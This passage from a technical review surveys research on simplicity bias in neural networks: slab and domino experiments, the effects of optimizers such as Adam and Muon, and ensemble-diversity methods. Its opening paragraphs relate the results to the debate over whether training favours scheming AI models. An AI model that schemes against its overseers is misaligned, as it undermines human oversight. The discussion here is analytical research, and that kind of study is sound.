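Neither Shah and colleagues nor Paren mention scheming, so their experiments bear on this debate only by analogy. The dominoes resemble the problem in one respect, since two different rules give the same outputs throughout training and so have the same training accuracy. For the result to count against scheming, a bias between image features would have to extend to goals and plans. It would also have to hold in large models that already have most of the abilities a schemer needs, much as the pretrained ResNet-50 could recognize birds before it saw Waterbirds. Finally, scheming would have to be the option that gradient descent is slower to reach.

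The last condition is the most doubtful. Carlsmith's argument is about how much computation a model does each time it runs, whereas the experiments with slabs and parities suggest that the bias depends on how long a rule takes to learn. A parity, for example, takes very little computation but a long time to learn. A memorized table uses far more of the network, yet networks learned the table instead when training runs were short and data was limited. If scheming were like the table, needing more computation but less time to learn, the bias seen in these experiments would not prevent it.

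## Optimizers, losses, initialization and other training choices

If networks use whichever rule they learn first, a different training procedure might make them learn a different rule first. Shah and colleagues tried the usual training choices on slab data, and almost none made a difference. Later work has found choices that change what a network learns, mostly when the simple feature is sometimes wrong.

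### Changes that had no effect on slabs

SGD multiplies every gradient by the same step size, so a weight with a small gradient moves slowly. RMSProp and Adam keep a running average of each weight's squared gradients and divide the weight's update by the square root of that average. A weight whose gradients are consistently small then moves about as fast as one whose gradients are large. This scaling could in principle help the network learn the slabs, because in the LSN calculation the gradient on the slab weight was 25 times smaller than the gradient on the linear one.

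Changing the optimizer or activation function did not reduce simplicity bias in experiments by Shah and colleagues. They trained networks with two layers of 100 units on LMS-7 and MS-(5,7), combining SGD, Adam and RMSProp with four activation functions: ReLU, leaky ReLU, PReLU (which learns how strongly to scale down negative inputs) and tanh (an S-shaped curve). In all 24 combinations of dataset, optimizer and activation function, the AUC was between 0.495 and 0.502 after redrawing the simplest coordinate, but stayed at about 1.0 after redrawing all the others.

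Dropout and weight decay had no effect on LMS-7 either, at dropout rates up to 10% and weight penalties up to 0.01. Dropout forces a network to predict with some units missing, but the network can do this by computing the same linear feature in many units, so it doesn't have to learn other features.

Several of the proofs about simplicity bias assume that the initial weights are very small. Shah and colleagues tested a range of sizes by multiplying the weights from two standard methods, Kaiming and Xavier initialization, by factors from 0.1 to 10. Both methods set the spread of the random weights according to the number of connections. The AUC after redrawing the linear coordinate stayed between 0.49 and 0.51, so the bias also appears with initial weights far larger than those proofs allow.

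Shah and colleagues tried 180 training settings on noisy LMS-7, varying the learning rate (step size) from 0.001 to 0.3, the batch size from 4 to 256, the weight decay, and the momentum (the share of the previous step that carries over into the next one). They selected the settings with the best validation accuracy, so they would have picked any network that had learned a slab. Apparently, none of the settings produced one. The search covered only SGD with a constant learning rate, and they caution that it does not rule out a solution based on SGD or its variants.

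### Giving the slabs a head start

One change did have a partial effect. Shah and colleagues first trained a network on data that contained only 7-slabs, until it classified every example correctly using one or more of them. They then mixed its weights with those of a random network:

M(α) = α·M(slab) + (1 − α)·M(random).

At α = 0 the mixed network is an ordinary random initialization, and at α = 1 it is the network that has already learned the slabs. They then replaced one slab coordinate, which the trained network ignored, with a linear coordinate. This turned the data into LMS-7 without affecting the trained network's accuracy. Finally, they trained the mixed network on the new data.

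Before this last step, the mixed networks relied only on the slabs. Afterwards, those with α up to 0.5 relied only on the linear coordinate. Those with a larger α still used the slabs, but much less than before. Even the network with α = 1, which had started with full accuracy, came to rely partly on the linear coordinate. Shah and colleagues suggest that this happened because its training loss was not yet zero.

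The fading factor 1/(1 + e^q) plausibly explains this pattern. If a network already uses the slabs to classify the examples confidently, its gradients are small and its reliance on the linear coordinate grows slowly. A network that has learned the slab rule only roughly has larger gradients, and can come to rely more on the linear coordinate than on the slabs. Below the threshold, networks stopped using a complex feature they were already using, so the bias affects more than which feature a network learns from scratch.

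To work as a remedy, the method needs training data in which the complex feature predicts the label and the simple one is absent, such as photographs of vehicles without digits. Whoever assembles such data must already know which feature the network would otherwise neglect. Pretraining on a large general dataset may have a similar effect without that knowledge, as it seems to have done for the birds in Waterbirds.

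### How Adam can bend a straight boundary

Vasudeva and colleagues argue in *The Rich and the Simple* that Adam resists simplicity bias better than SGD. Their theory concerns data like LSN, but with clusters of points instead of exact values. The negative examples form one cluster on the horizontal axis, to the left of zero. The positive examples form two clusters to the right of zero, one above the axis and one below. In one experiment, the centres are at (−0.375, 0), (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3). The horizontal coordinate x₁ is the simple feature, and the vertical coordinate x₂ behaves like a 3-slab.

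The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units with fixed output weights of +1 or −1. As in LSN, the gradient on a unit's vertical weight is small because the contributions of the upper and lower positive clusters nearly cancel. Vasudeva and colleagues prove that, under gradient flow, every unit's weight vector turns until it points left or right. The network's prediction then depends only on the sign of x₁, so the decision boundary is a vertical line.

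The analysis of Adam uses a simplified version without averaging, in which each weight moves by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. A small gradient therefore moves a weight as far as a large one. A unit with output weight +1 that starts pointing slightly upwards is active a little more often for the upper positive cluster than for the lower one, so its vertical weight gets a slight upward pull. The sign rule moves this weight as far as the horizontal one, and the unit ends up pointing along (1, 1). Units with the same output weight that start pointing slightly downwards end up along (1, −1). For units with output weight −1, the vertical weight moves up and down in alternating steps, so these units end up along (−1, 0).

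If the network has many units, about a quarter of them go to each of the first two directions and half to the third. The output is then proportional to

¼·max(0, x₁ + x₂) + ¼·max(0, x₁ − x₂) − ½·max(0, −x₁).

This is zero where 3x₁ + x₂ = 0 above the horizontal axis and where 3x₁ − x₂ = 0 below it. The boundary therefore bends at the origin and leans towards the negative cluster on both sides. The table shows the resulting distances for the three centres given above.

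| Boundary | Distance to the positive centres | Distance to the negative centre |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent: x₁ = 0 | 0.225 | 0.375 |
| Sign rule: 3x₁ + x₂ = 0, mirrored below the axis | 0.308 | 0.356 |
| Widest margin: 2x₁ + x₂ = 0, mirrored below the axis | 0.335 | 0.335 |

The sign rule recovers most of the margin that gradient descent loses. The gain in accuracy is much smaller, because the straight boundary already classifies about 99.4% of the examples correctly when the clusters have a standard deviation of 0.1. In that setting, Adam's test accuracy was 0.55 percentage points higher. In the other settings Vasudeva and colleagues describe, the gain was 0.2 to 0.6 points.

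The two theorems assume unlimited data and only two input coordinates. The limit on coordinates matters because the sign rule amplifies every small gradient, including the accidental gradients of coordinates that carry no information. Adam still had a small advantage in experiments with 20 and 100 coordinates. The bend was also weaker when Adam trained on batches of 50 examples than when it used the whole dataset at each step.

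Vasudeva and colleagues also analyse Adam with averaging, in the limit where each cluster shrinks to a point, so both coordinates predict the label perfectly, as in LSN. With the centres above, about 30% of the units end up responding to the vertical coordinate under Adam or the sign rule, compared with 15% under gradient descent. Without noise coordinates, gradient descent doesn't produce a perfectly straight boundary either.

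### Adam and SGD on dominoes and benchmarks

Vasudeva and colleagues then trained two sizes of ResNet from random weights on domino images, with the digit matching the label in 95% or 99% of them. They measured worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images, on images with the digit blacked out, and on ordinary images after retraining the last layer on balanced data. All figures are percentages, averaged over five runs.

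| Network and correlation | Optimizer | Ordinary images | Digit blacked out | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 95% | SGD | 0.8 | 1.7 | 71.0 |
| ResNet-18, 95% | Adam | 14.2 | 20.6 | 84.7 |
| ResNet-18, 99% | SGD | 0.0 | 0.0 | 60.4 |
| ResNet-18, 99% | Adam | 0.2 | 0.4 | 71.4 |
| ResNet-34, 95% | SGD | 0.2 | 0.0 | 59.3 |
| ResNet-34, 95% | Adam | 9.6 | 18.3 | 82.7 |
| ResNet-34, 99% | SGD | 0.2 | 0.0 | 47.6 |
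| ResNet-34, 99% | Adam | 0.1 | 3.3 | 69.1 |

Adam made the vehicle much easier to decode, with gains of 11 to 23 points in the last column, but it had far less effect on the networks' predictions. Even at 95% correlation, the networks trained with Adam misclassified at least 85% of the images in the worst group because they still relied on the digit. At 99% correlation, networks trained with either optimizer almost never predicted against the digit.

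The comparison may also put SGD at a disadvantage. Vasudeva and colleagues started SGD at a learning rate of 0.001 on the dominoes, whereas Shah and colleagues used 0.05 with momentum. Kirichenko and colleagues found that, at 95% correlation, the vehicle could be decoded almost as well as from a network trained on photographs alone. The SGD networks in the table fall well short of that, so better settings might close part of the gap.

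Results on four standard benchmarks were mixed. These experiments started from a pretrained ResNet-50 for images and the pretrained language model BERT for text. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Task | Spurious feature | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | kind of bird | background | 72.0 ± 0.9 | 73.4 ± 2.6 |
| CelebA | blond hair or not | gender | 67.6 ± 3.1 | 68.2 ± 2.7 |
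| MultiNLI | whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | negation words | 54.4 ± 1.6 | 67.2 ± 1.9 |
| CivilComments | toxic comment or not | mention of a demographic group | 43.7 ± 4.2 | 69.6 ± 2.2 |

Vasudeva and colleagues describe Adam's worst-group accuracy as significantly better than SGD's, but the differences on the two image datasets are within the margins of error. The differences on text are large, but on CivilComments SGD's average accuracy was also much lower (73.0% against 83.7%), so SGD may simply have trained BERT badly. MultiNLI is better evidence because average accuracy differed by less than two points, while worst-group accuracy differed by almost thirteen. This suggests that the network trained with Adam relied less on negation words.

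They also used artificial data with a setup taken from Qiu and colleagues. Each input was a list of 50 entries, each +1 or −1. The core feature was the sign of x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₈, which depends on eight entries. The spurious feature was one other entry, which agreed with the core feature in 90% of examples. A small network reached 89.6% test accuracy with SGD and 97.9% with Adam. The network trained with Adam learned the spurious feature early and then largely forgot it, while the one trained with SGD retained it.

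The figures above are for initial weights of the usual Kaiming size. When Vasudeva and colleagues made these weights ten times smaller, SGD improved to 96.1% while Adam stayed at 97.8%, so the gap shrank from eight points to less than two. In LMS-7, by contrast, the size of the initial weights made no difference to the networks' reliance on the linear coordinate.

### Why the results for Adam are compatible

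Shah and colleagues found that Adam made no difference, but Vasudeva and colleagues found that it made a considerable one. Their experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflicting results.

The first is whether the simple feature always predicts the label. In LMS-7 and MS-(5,7) it does, so a network can keep reducing its loss without using any other feature. In the dominoes at 95% correlation, it is wrong for one image in twenty, and those images still provide a gradient for learning the vehicle. Adam may just make better use of that gradient, which is present with either optimizer. Its advantage on ordinary images almost vanished as the correlation rose from 95% to 99%, so it may have none at 100%. Neither group tested Adam on fully correlated dominoes.

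The two groups also measured different things. Shah and colleagues measured reliance but not decodability. Judged by reliance, the networks in the domino table mostly ignore the vehicle whichever optimizer trained them. Decodability differs more between optimizers, so an optimizer can make the vehicle easier to decode while barely changing the network's answers.

A third difference is the random rotation that Shah and colleagues applied to the slab data. Rotation does not affect gradient descent, but the sign rule treats each input coordinate separately, so it depends on how the features line up with the coordinates. If the gradient is 0.5 along the linear feature and 0.02 along the slab, and each feature has its own input, the sign rule moves both weights by 1. Rotating the inputs by 30 degrees changes the gradient to 0.42 for one input and 0.27 for the other, and the sign rule still moves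 both weights by 1. In terms of the original features, this is a step of 1.37 along the linear feature and 0.37 along the slab. With a slab gradient of −0.02 instead, the rotated gradient would be 0.44 and 0.23 and the step would be the same, so the movement along the slab no longer depends on the slab gradient.

The theorem of Vasudeva and colleagues relies on units following their small slab gradients in opposite directions, but after a rotation those gradients have little effect on the sign rule's updates. This may be why Adam did not help on the rotated slabs. Training the same networks on unrotated slabs would be a simple test.

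### Muon and the cost of learning everything at once

Muon, a more recent optimizer, has spread quickly because it trains networks faster. It equalizes gradients in a way that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. The gradients of the weights between two layers form a matrix, which singular value decomposition breaks into independent directions, each with a strength. Muon keeps the directions and sets all their strengths to approximately 1. If the gradient has one direction of strength 0.5 and another of strength 0.02, gradient descent moves 25 times as far along the first, while Muon moves about equally far along both. Rotating the inputs doesn't change this, so Muon would be a better test than Adam of whether equalizing gradients helps networks learn slabs.

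Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, argue that Muon's speed has a drawback. They first study networks with two layers of weights and no activation function, trained from small weights on a squared-error loss. Gradient descent learns the components of the target one at a time, strongest first, taking time proportional to 1/s for a component of strength s. A simplified Muon, which computes the decomposition exactly and omits momentum, learns all the components at once at the same speed, so it finishes the weaker ones first, in time proportional to √s. For components of strength 9 and 1, gradient descent takes nine times as long to learn the weaker one as the stronger one, while simplified Muon takes a third as long.

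Dragutinović and colleagues use "simplicity bias" to mean learning one component after another, rather than a preference for simple decision boundaries. Their first experiment illustrates the difference. They added one bright pixel to each MNIST training image, at a position that depended on the digit, so that both the pixel and the handwriting predicted the label perfectly. They then tested networks on images where the pixel's position indicated a different digit from the handwritten one. A small convolutional network mostly followed the handwriting when trained with SGD and the pixel when trained with Muon.

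The pixel is the simpler feature when simplicity is measured by the number of linear pieces, because a single weighted sum per class is enough to classify by it perfectly. SGD nevertheless favoured the handwriting, which covers many more pixels. This fits a preference for available features, as Hermann and colleagues define availability, better than a preference for simple boundaries. When the pixel in the training images was faint, SGD reached higher accuracy than Muon on images without it, but Muon did better once the pixel was bright enough. Dragutinović and colleagues conclude that no optimizer is best for all data with spurious features. They compare the highest accuracy each network reached during training, which a developer could identify only by testing on images with the spurious feature removed.

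Two further experiments test whether networks learn structure shared by several tasks. In one, each of seven sources encoded the numbers 1 to 4 differently, and the network had to translate each number into a fixed output vector for one of seven destinations. All source-destination pairs shared the same hidden layer, and training covered only 14 of the 49 pairs. The network trained with SGD also gave the right answers for the other 35, while the one trained with simplified Muon learned the 14 pairs perfectly but failed on the rest.

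Dragutinović and colleagues explain this by the number of routes that benefit from each solution. A representation that all routes share gets gradient from all of them, so under gradient descent it grows much faster than separate solutions for individual routes. Simplified Muon removes this advantage by removing differences in gradient strength. In support of this explanation, the hidden layer used about four directions after SGD, as many as the task requires, and many more after simplified Muon.

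In the other experiment, small Transformers with two layers learned to continue sequences that count around a circle of eight numbers. With a step of 3, for example, a sequence runs 1, 4, 7, 2, 5, 8, 3, 6 and then repeats. The training sequences used steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, but not −2. The Transformer trained with SGD continued sequences with a step of −2 almost as well as those with a step of 2, while the one trained with Muon continued the sequences with a step of −2 poorly. The result was the same with more attention heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism) and when the missing step was −1.

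These networks are small and take minutes to train. In the last experiment, the Transformer learned with SGD only when its first layer had a learning rate five times as high as its second. Dragutinović and colleagues acknowledge that they have not answered the question for large models, which nobody yet knows how to train stably with SGD. Still, their results show why removing simplicity bias does not always help. The simple solution fails in the dominoes when the digit stops matching the label, but it is the only one that extends to new cases in the route and circle tasks.

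### The loss and the activation function

A gradient that fades as the network classifies examples better can make the bias worse, but the bias can arise without it. Vasudeva and colleagues prove that gradient descent learns the straight boundary even with a linear loss, −q, whose slope is always −1, so every example contributes fully to the gradient however well the network classifies it. This theorem and the hinge-loss theorem of Shah and colleagues are evidence that the loss function, which one of the NeurIPS referees had suspected of causing the bias, is not a complete explanation.

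Pezeshki and colleagues designed spectral decoupling to counter the fading by penalizing large logits. Suppose the penalty adds 0.05·q² to the logistic loss, where q is an example's logit. The example's gradient is then zero when 1/(1 + e^q) equals 0.1·q, which happens at a logit of about 1.63. This prevents the simple feature from growing without limit and keeps the factor 1/(1 + e^q) near 0.16 instead of letting it shrink towards zero. But if the simple feature alone can bring every example to that logit, the combined gradient of the loss and penalty is zero for all weights, including those for the slab. Such a penalty should therefore help more when the simple feature leaves some examples below that logit.

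Four activation functions changed nothing on slabs, but a different one shifted the networks' preference in the digit collages of *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*. Rescaling the activation function's input also shifted their preference in the task with digits and coloured bands that Teney and colleagues used.

### Training on parts of an image

In *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging*, Farndale and colleagues change the training task instead of the optimizer. Self-supervised training uses images without labels. A common method alters each image in two ways, for example by cropping, and trains a network to give both versions similar embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that summarizes an image. A simple feature that survives the alterations can be enough to make the embeddings similar, so the network may neglect more complex features.

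SpliCER divides the image into parts and gives each part its own network. A main network embeds the whole image, and each section of that embedding has to match the embedding of one part. On a domino, one section would have to match the digit and another the photograph. Information about the digit would not help with the photograph's section, so the main network would have to learn something about the vehicle. After training, the main network works alone on undivided images.

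Farndale and colleagues tested SpliCER on microscope images of tissue in which each channel shows a different protein, and used the channels as the parts. They compared it with ordinary self-supervised training and with a variant that matches the whole embedding to every part, using two standard losses, VICReg and SimCLR. The table gives classification accuracy in percent.

| Method | Loss | Cell types (simple) | T cells (complex) |
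|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | VICReg | 88.2 | 56.7 |
| Whole embedding matched to every part | VICReg | 67.2 | 52.2 |
| SpliCER | VICReg | 90.0 | 81.4 |
| Ordinary training | SimCLR | 89.7 | 55.4 |
| Whole embedding matched to every part | SimCLR | 84.1 | 68.9 |
| SpliCER | SimCLR | 89.5 | 84.7 |

SpliCER raised accuracy on the complex task by 25 to 29 points over ordinary training and hardly changed it on the simple one. The variant did worse because image parts that lack a feature make the main network less likely to learn it. SpliCER works only if someone can separate the features by cutting up the image, which is easy for channels and domino halves but impossible for a swan's shape and colour. A classifier built on a better embedding may still ignore the complex feature if the digit predicts every label.

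### The choices compared

| Training choice | Effect | Setting | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam or RMSProp instead of SGD | none on reliance | rotated slabs, simple feature always right | consistent over 24 combinations, but only one network size |
| Adam instead of SGD | complex feature much easier to decode, little change in reliance | dominoes at 95% and 99% correlation | two networks, five runs each; SGD possibly poorly tuned |
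| Adam instead of SGD | better worst-group accuracy on text, no clear change on images | four benchmarks, pretrained networks | good for MultiNLI, weak for the others |
| Muon instead of SGD | stronger reliance on a faint spurious pixel, less on a bright one | marked digits | one small network |
| Muon or its simplified form instead of SGD | worse on unseen combinations | route and circle tasks | clear results, but very small networks |
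| ReLU variants or tanh | none | rotated slabs | consistent over three optimizers |
| Other activation functions | can shift reliance to the complex feature | digit collages, digits with coloured bands | small image tasks |
| Dropout, weight decay | none | LMS-7 | two network depths |
| Learning rate, batch size, momentum | none | noisy LMS-7 | strong for SGD with a constant learning rate |
| Smaller initial weights | none on slabs; core feature learned better with SGD on lists of ±1 | LMS-7; lists with 90% correlation | one small network in each setting |
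| Starting from a network that uses the complex feature | complex feature partly retained | LMS-7, α above 0.5 | one experiment |
| Self-supervised training on parts | complex feature much easier to decode | tissue images | two losses; requires separable parts |

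## Making models differ with the training data alone

If one network uses only the digit in a domino, a group of networks might between them use the photograph as well. The simplest such group is a plain ensemble, in which engineers train the same architecture several times from different random weights and average the predictions. Ensembling often raises accuracy, and Shah and colleagues tested whether it also counteracts simplicity bias.

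### When averaging helps

Shah and colleagues first tested data in which all the coordinates were 5-slabs, so no feature was simpler than the others. They kept the training set small enough that single networks overfit and reached only about 75% accuracy on new examples. Networks with different random starting weights relied on different slabs. Averaging five of them improved accuracy by about 15%, and averaging ten by about 20%.

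Independent errors would produce gains of this size. If five networks are each right 75% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. With ten networks and a coin toss to settle ties, the vote is right 95.1% of the time.

The second test used noisy LMS-7 with half of the examples in the uninformative band, so a classifier could reach at most 75% accuracy using the linear coordinate but 100% using any single 7-slab coordinate. The networks all relied on the linear coordinate and misclassified the same examples. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks stayed at 75%, because averaging can't correct an error that every member makes.

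Shah and colleagues suggest that ensembles succeed in practice by combining several simple but noisy features, such as colour and texture, rather than by learning complex ones such as shape. An ensemble can learn a complex feature only if something stops the later networks from learning what the first one learned. Several methods attempt this using only the labelled training set.

### Penalizing aligned gradients

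Teney also led *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021), which trains many classifiers side by side and penalizes them for responding to the same parts of the input. The penalty uses each classifier's input gradient, whose entries give the rate at which the classifier's score changes with each input number. If a classifier ignores the photograph, all its entries for the photograph are zero.

The classifiers all receive the same list of features h, and training minimizes

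L = Σᵢ Rᵢ + λ·Σ ∇gᵢ(h)·∇gⱼ(h),

where the second sum runs over all pairs of classifiers and averages over the training examples. Rᵢ is the ordinary classification loss of classifier i, gᵢ is its score for the class it predicts, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose h contains only two numbers, one for the digit and one for the vehicle. Classifier A has the gradient (3, 0), so it uses only the digit. Classifier B has the gradient (2, 1), so it uses both but mostly the digit. The dot product is 3·2 + 0·1 = 6, and with λ = 0.1 this pair adds 0.6 to the loss. If B's gradient changes to (1, 2), the pair adds 0.3, and at (0, 3) it adds nothing. Each unit decrease in B's digit entry lowers the penalty by 0.3, and increasing its vehicle entry doesn't change the penalty. Shrinking both entries would also lower the penalty, but B's scores would then move towards zero and its classification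 loss would rise.

Two networks can have different weights and still compute the same function, so comparing weights, though easier than comparing gradients, wouldn't show whether the networks' functions differ. For example, if two hidden units trade places and take their outgoing weights with them, the list of weights changes but the function doesn't. The input gradient depends only on the function, so the swap doesn't change it.

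The penalty takes a lot of computation because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of classifiers, from 28 pairs for eight classifiers to 2,016 for 64. Each training step also differentiates an expression that already contains gradients. The supplement to the conference version, *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2022), gives computation as the reason for dividing the model in two. A pretrained ResNet extracts the features, and only the small classifiers on top of it, each with two hidden layers, have to differ.

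The main test used collages of four small images: a handwritten digit, an item of clothing, a photograph from CIFAR-10 and a house number. In training, each image predicted the label. Each of four test sets kept one image informative and drew the other three at random. Ordinary training produced networks that were almost perfect when the digit was informative and close to chance otherwise. With the penalty, the set of classifiers also included, for each of the other three images, at least one that did better than chance when only that image was informative. The score for each test set came from the classifier that did best on it, and someone without those test sets would not know which classifier to pick.

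The method also achieved state-of-the-art results at the time on two benchmarks closer to ordinary photographs. In BAR, the training images show people performing actions in typical surroundings, and the test images show people performing them in unusual surroundings. PACS tests a classifier on a style of picture, such as sketches, that was absent from its training data.

In his doctoral thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis objects that methods of this kind rely on a pretrained model to learn the features. If that model has discarded the information about the vehicle, no penalty on the classifiers above it can recover that information.

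### Removing the directions the first model used

Morwani and colleagues train their models one after another. They had found that a network with one hidden layer depends on only a few directions in its input, so they take those directions away before training the second network. The procedure, which they call OrthoP, has four steps:

1. Train a network f on the inputs x.
2. Find the few directions in which its first-layer weights are largest, and let P be the projection onto them.
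3. Train a second network on x − Px, which contains everything except those directions.
4. Average the logits of the two networks.

On the data in Morwani and colleagues' theorem about simplicity bias, the first network uses only the linear coordinate, and they prove that the second uses only the others. The two networks' outputs are then statistically independent within each class, which is when averaging them helps most. The second network may still ignore most of the other coordinates, because the result doesn't establish how many it uses.

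They tested the method on features from a frozen ResNet-50, and measured how far the two networks' mistakes overlap. Mistake diversity is

1 − (examples both networks get wrong) / (mistakes of the network that makes fewer).

If one network makes 100 mistakes, the other makes 80, and they share 60, the mistake diversity is 1 − 60/80, or 25%. The second measure is the correlation between the two networks' logits within each class. The table compares two independently trained networks with two trained by OrthoP. All figures are percentages.

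| Dataset | Mistake diversity, independent | Mistake diversity, OrthoP | Logit correlation, independent | Logit correlation, OrthoP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 3.9 | 21.2 | 99.9 | 90.9 |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 6.6 | 11.4 | 99.3 | 91.0 |
| Waterbirds | 2.9 | 14.5 | 99.7 | 93.8 |
| Dominoes | 0.0 | 5.6 | 99.8 | 78.7 |

Independently trained networks were nearly identical, even on natural images. OrthoP made them differ more on every dataset, though for the dominoes the gain in mistake diversity is smaller than the margin of error of 7.9 points. The networks were still far from independent. On Waterbirds, the more accurate of the two shared about 85% of its mistakes with the other. The theorem requires outputs to be independent within each class, but those of a ResNet-50 probably are not, so removing one direction leaves related information in the rest.

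When Morwani and colleagues added random noise to the ResNet-50 features, the OrthoP pair lost much less accuracy than a pair of independent networks. OrthoP also adds little computation, since it needs only one extra small network. But this kind of noise disturbs all directions alike, whereas a spurious feature fails on its own while the other features stay intact. The experiment therefore supports OrthoP as a defence against noise but doesn't show how well it protects against the failure of a spurious feature.

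### Training in rounds with blocked directions

Yunis applies a similar idea to every layer except the last, and without a pretrained extractor. He trains a network until it converges and decomposes each weight matrix into singular vectors. From each matrix, he takes the three input-side directions with the largest singular values and adds them to a list Ṽ. He then starts again from fresh weights, and at every step of the new round replaces the gradient ∇W with

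∇W·(I − ṼṼᵀ),

which deletes the part of the gradient that lies along the listed directions. He applies the same projection to the weights themselves, because momentum could otherwise carry them back. At the end of the round, three more directions per matrix join the list.

If a unit's gradient is 0.5 along a linear feature and 0.02 along a slab, and the first round has put the linear direction on the list, the projection reduces the 0.5 to 0 and leaves the 0.02 unchanged. The slab's signal is as weak as before, but nothing competes with it, and the loss stays high until the network finds another way to fit the data. Yunis calls the procedure projected gradient descent (PGD). It is unrelated to the PGD attack used in adversarial training.

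He ran it for up to 50 rounds on the original, fully correlated dominoes, using a fully connected network with four layers and 256 hidden units per layer. After 50 rounds the list contains 150 directions per matrix, so the inner layers have lost more than half of their 256 directions. To test which part of the image a network relied on, he replaced the digit or the photograph in each test image with one from the opposite class and kept the label. A network that uses only the digit gets every image wrong when the digit is replaced and none wrong when the photograph is replaced.

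The first network behaved this way, and its two strongest first-layer directions were templates for the two digits. After these were blocked, the networks in the middle rounds picked up finer and finer details of the digit's strokes instead of relying on the photograph. They came to rely mainly on the photograph only in late rounds, after the list had removed most of what distinguishes a 0 from a 1. Exchanging the photograph then caused errors on more than 60% of the images, and in some rounds more than 70%. This is roughly what one would expect from a network that uses only the photograph, since a network that recognizes the vehicle 70% of the time would be wrong 70% of the time after the exchange.

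The method therefore changes which features the networks rely on in the case where no ordinary training choice did, but the later networks are worse classifiers. Their training error stayed near zero while their error on new dominoes rose from round to round. Yunis attributes the increase to the photographs being more complex.

He also fitted linear probes for the vehicle to the combined middle-layer activations of five networks. Accuracy was 65.1% for networks from early rounds and 69.3% for networks from late ones. Yunis considers the difference significant, but the margin of error on the second figure is 3.9 points, so the evidence is weak. Shah and colleagues' linear classifier reached 68.9% on the photographs themselves, so the late networks may not have made the vehicle easier to decode than it is from raw pixels. The exchange test is much better evidence that the late networks used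 the vehicle.

Two comparisons help show what made the difference. In one, Yunis treated all the weights as a single long list and blocked only directions in that much larger space. The networks still ignored the photograph, probably because two long lists can be at right angles without differing in any important way. In the other, he trained with Muon for several rounds without blocking anything, and the networks still did not use the photograph, so equalizing the gradients was not enough on these dominoes, at least for this network.

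### Different directions, same feature

The middle rounds show a weakness in all these methods. Each network used directions at right angles to those of earlier networks, but all of them still relied on the digit. A handwritten 0 covers many pixels, so one classifier can detect its left side and another its right side. Their input gradients don't overlap, so the alignment penalty for the pair is zero, even though both will fail when the digit stops predicting the label.

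Yunis describes an even more trivial way to satisfy such a constraint. Suppose one direction has the entry 1 for the first input and 0.1 for each of 100 others, and a second direction has 1 for the first input and −0.1 for each of the others. Their dot product is 1 − 100·0.01 = 0, so they are at right angles. But if the 100 other inputs roughly cancel out, both directions give roughly the value of the first input. A network can also satisfy the constraint in its inner layers by moving an old feature to different units and undoing the rearrangement in the next layer.

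The opposite error can occur when different features occupy the same pixels. A swan's colour and shape do, so a classifier that uses colour and one that uses shape may have overlapping gradients even though the features mean different things. A penalty on overlap between pixel gradients could then discourage the pair of models we want.

These weaknesses probably explain why blocking directions did not help on a larger task. Yunis trained groups of ten ResNet-18 networks on ten classes of ImageNet, then fitted a linear probe to each group's combined activations to classify the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. He compared the groups with one network four times as wide, which has about 16 times as many weights as a single ResNet-18.

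| Networks | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| One wide network | 25.1% ± 0.6 |
| Ten networks, different random weights | 29.8% ± 0.4 |
| Ten networks, blocked directions | 30.4% ± 0.3 |
| Ten networks, penalty on similar activations | 35.7% ± 0.3 |

The plain ensemble beat the wide network, a result that Yunis credits to Zhang and Bottou (2023). This fits the first slab test, since photographs may contain many features of similar complexity, in which case random starting weights lead networks to different features. Blocking directions added almost nothing to the plain ensemble's advantage. All ten blocked networks started from the same random weights, so blocking did about as much as changing those weights would have.

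To find out why, Yunis measured how similarly the networks in each group represent images. He used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which first computes the dot product between the activations for every pair of images in a batch. If K holds these numbers for one network and L holds them for another, after centring the activations, then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (‖K‖·‖L‖),

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The value is 1 if both networks treat the same images as alike. Rearranging the units of a network doesn't change K, so CKA can't mistake a rearrangement for a new feature. The blocked networks were about as similar to one another by this measure as the networks in the plain ensemble. Yunis concludes that they had very likely rediscovered the same features in rearranged form.

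He then used CKA as a penalty, comparing each new network at every step with one earlier network chosen at random. The last row of the table shows the result, a gain of about six points over the plain ensemble. But the probe measures how useful the features are for a new task, so the gain doesn't establish that the penalty would make a network use the photograph in a domino.

The CKA penalty did not improve ensembles of language models. Yunis trained groups of six small Transformers on simple stories and measured their loss on Simple English Wikipedia. The ensemble trained without the penalty had a loss of 7.68, and those trained with five versions of it had losses between 7.69 and 7.72. The penalty made the activations less similar, but the gradients of the prediction loss stayed as similar as they were without it, which suggests that the penalty changed the networks' activations without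 changing their behaviour.

Comparing outputs avoids that problem, because two networks that give different answers must compute different functions. Yunis tried rewarding disagreement between the models' predictions. He also tried giving more weight to words that an earlier model had predicted wrongly or with little confidence. The losses ranged from 7.65 to 7.69, which was not a clear improvement on the plain ensemble. He suspects that useful and useless disagreement cancelled out, since a model can disagree with the others by finding a valid alternative or by being wrong.

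### Choosing among the models

Even a perfect method would leave a user with several models and no way to choose among them using the training data. Suppose one network classifies dominoes by the digit and another by the vehicle. Both label every training image correctly, but they disagree on a 1 above an automobile. The training data doesn't show whether that image belongs to the class of 1s or the class of automobiles.

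*Evading the Simplicity Bias* acknowledges that performing well when the data change requires information beyond ordinary training examples, and that training diverse models only postpones the need for this information until a model has to be selected.

Models are usually selected by their accuracy on held-out examples from the training source, which would tend to undo the benefit. The digit network scores about 100% on new dominoes, and a network that relies on the photograph scores lower because photographs are harder to classify. In Yunis's experiment, selecting by this accuracy would mean choosing a network from the earliest rounds.

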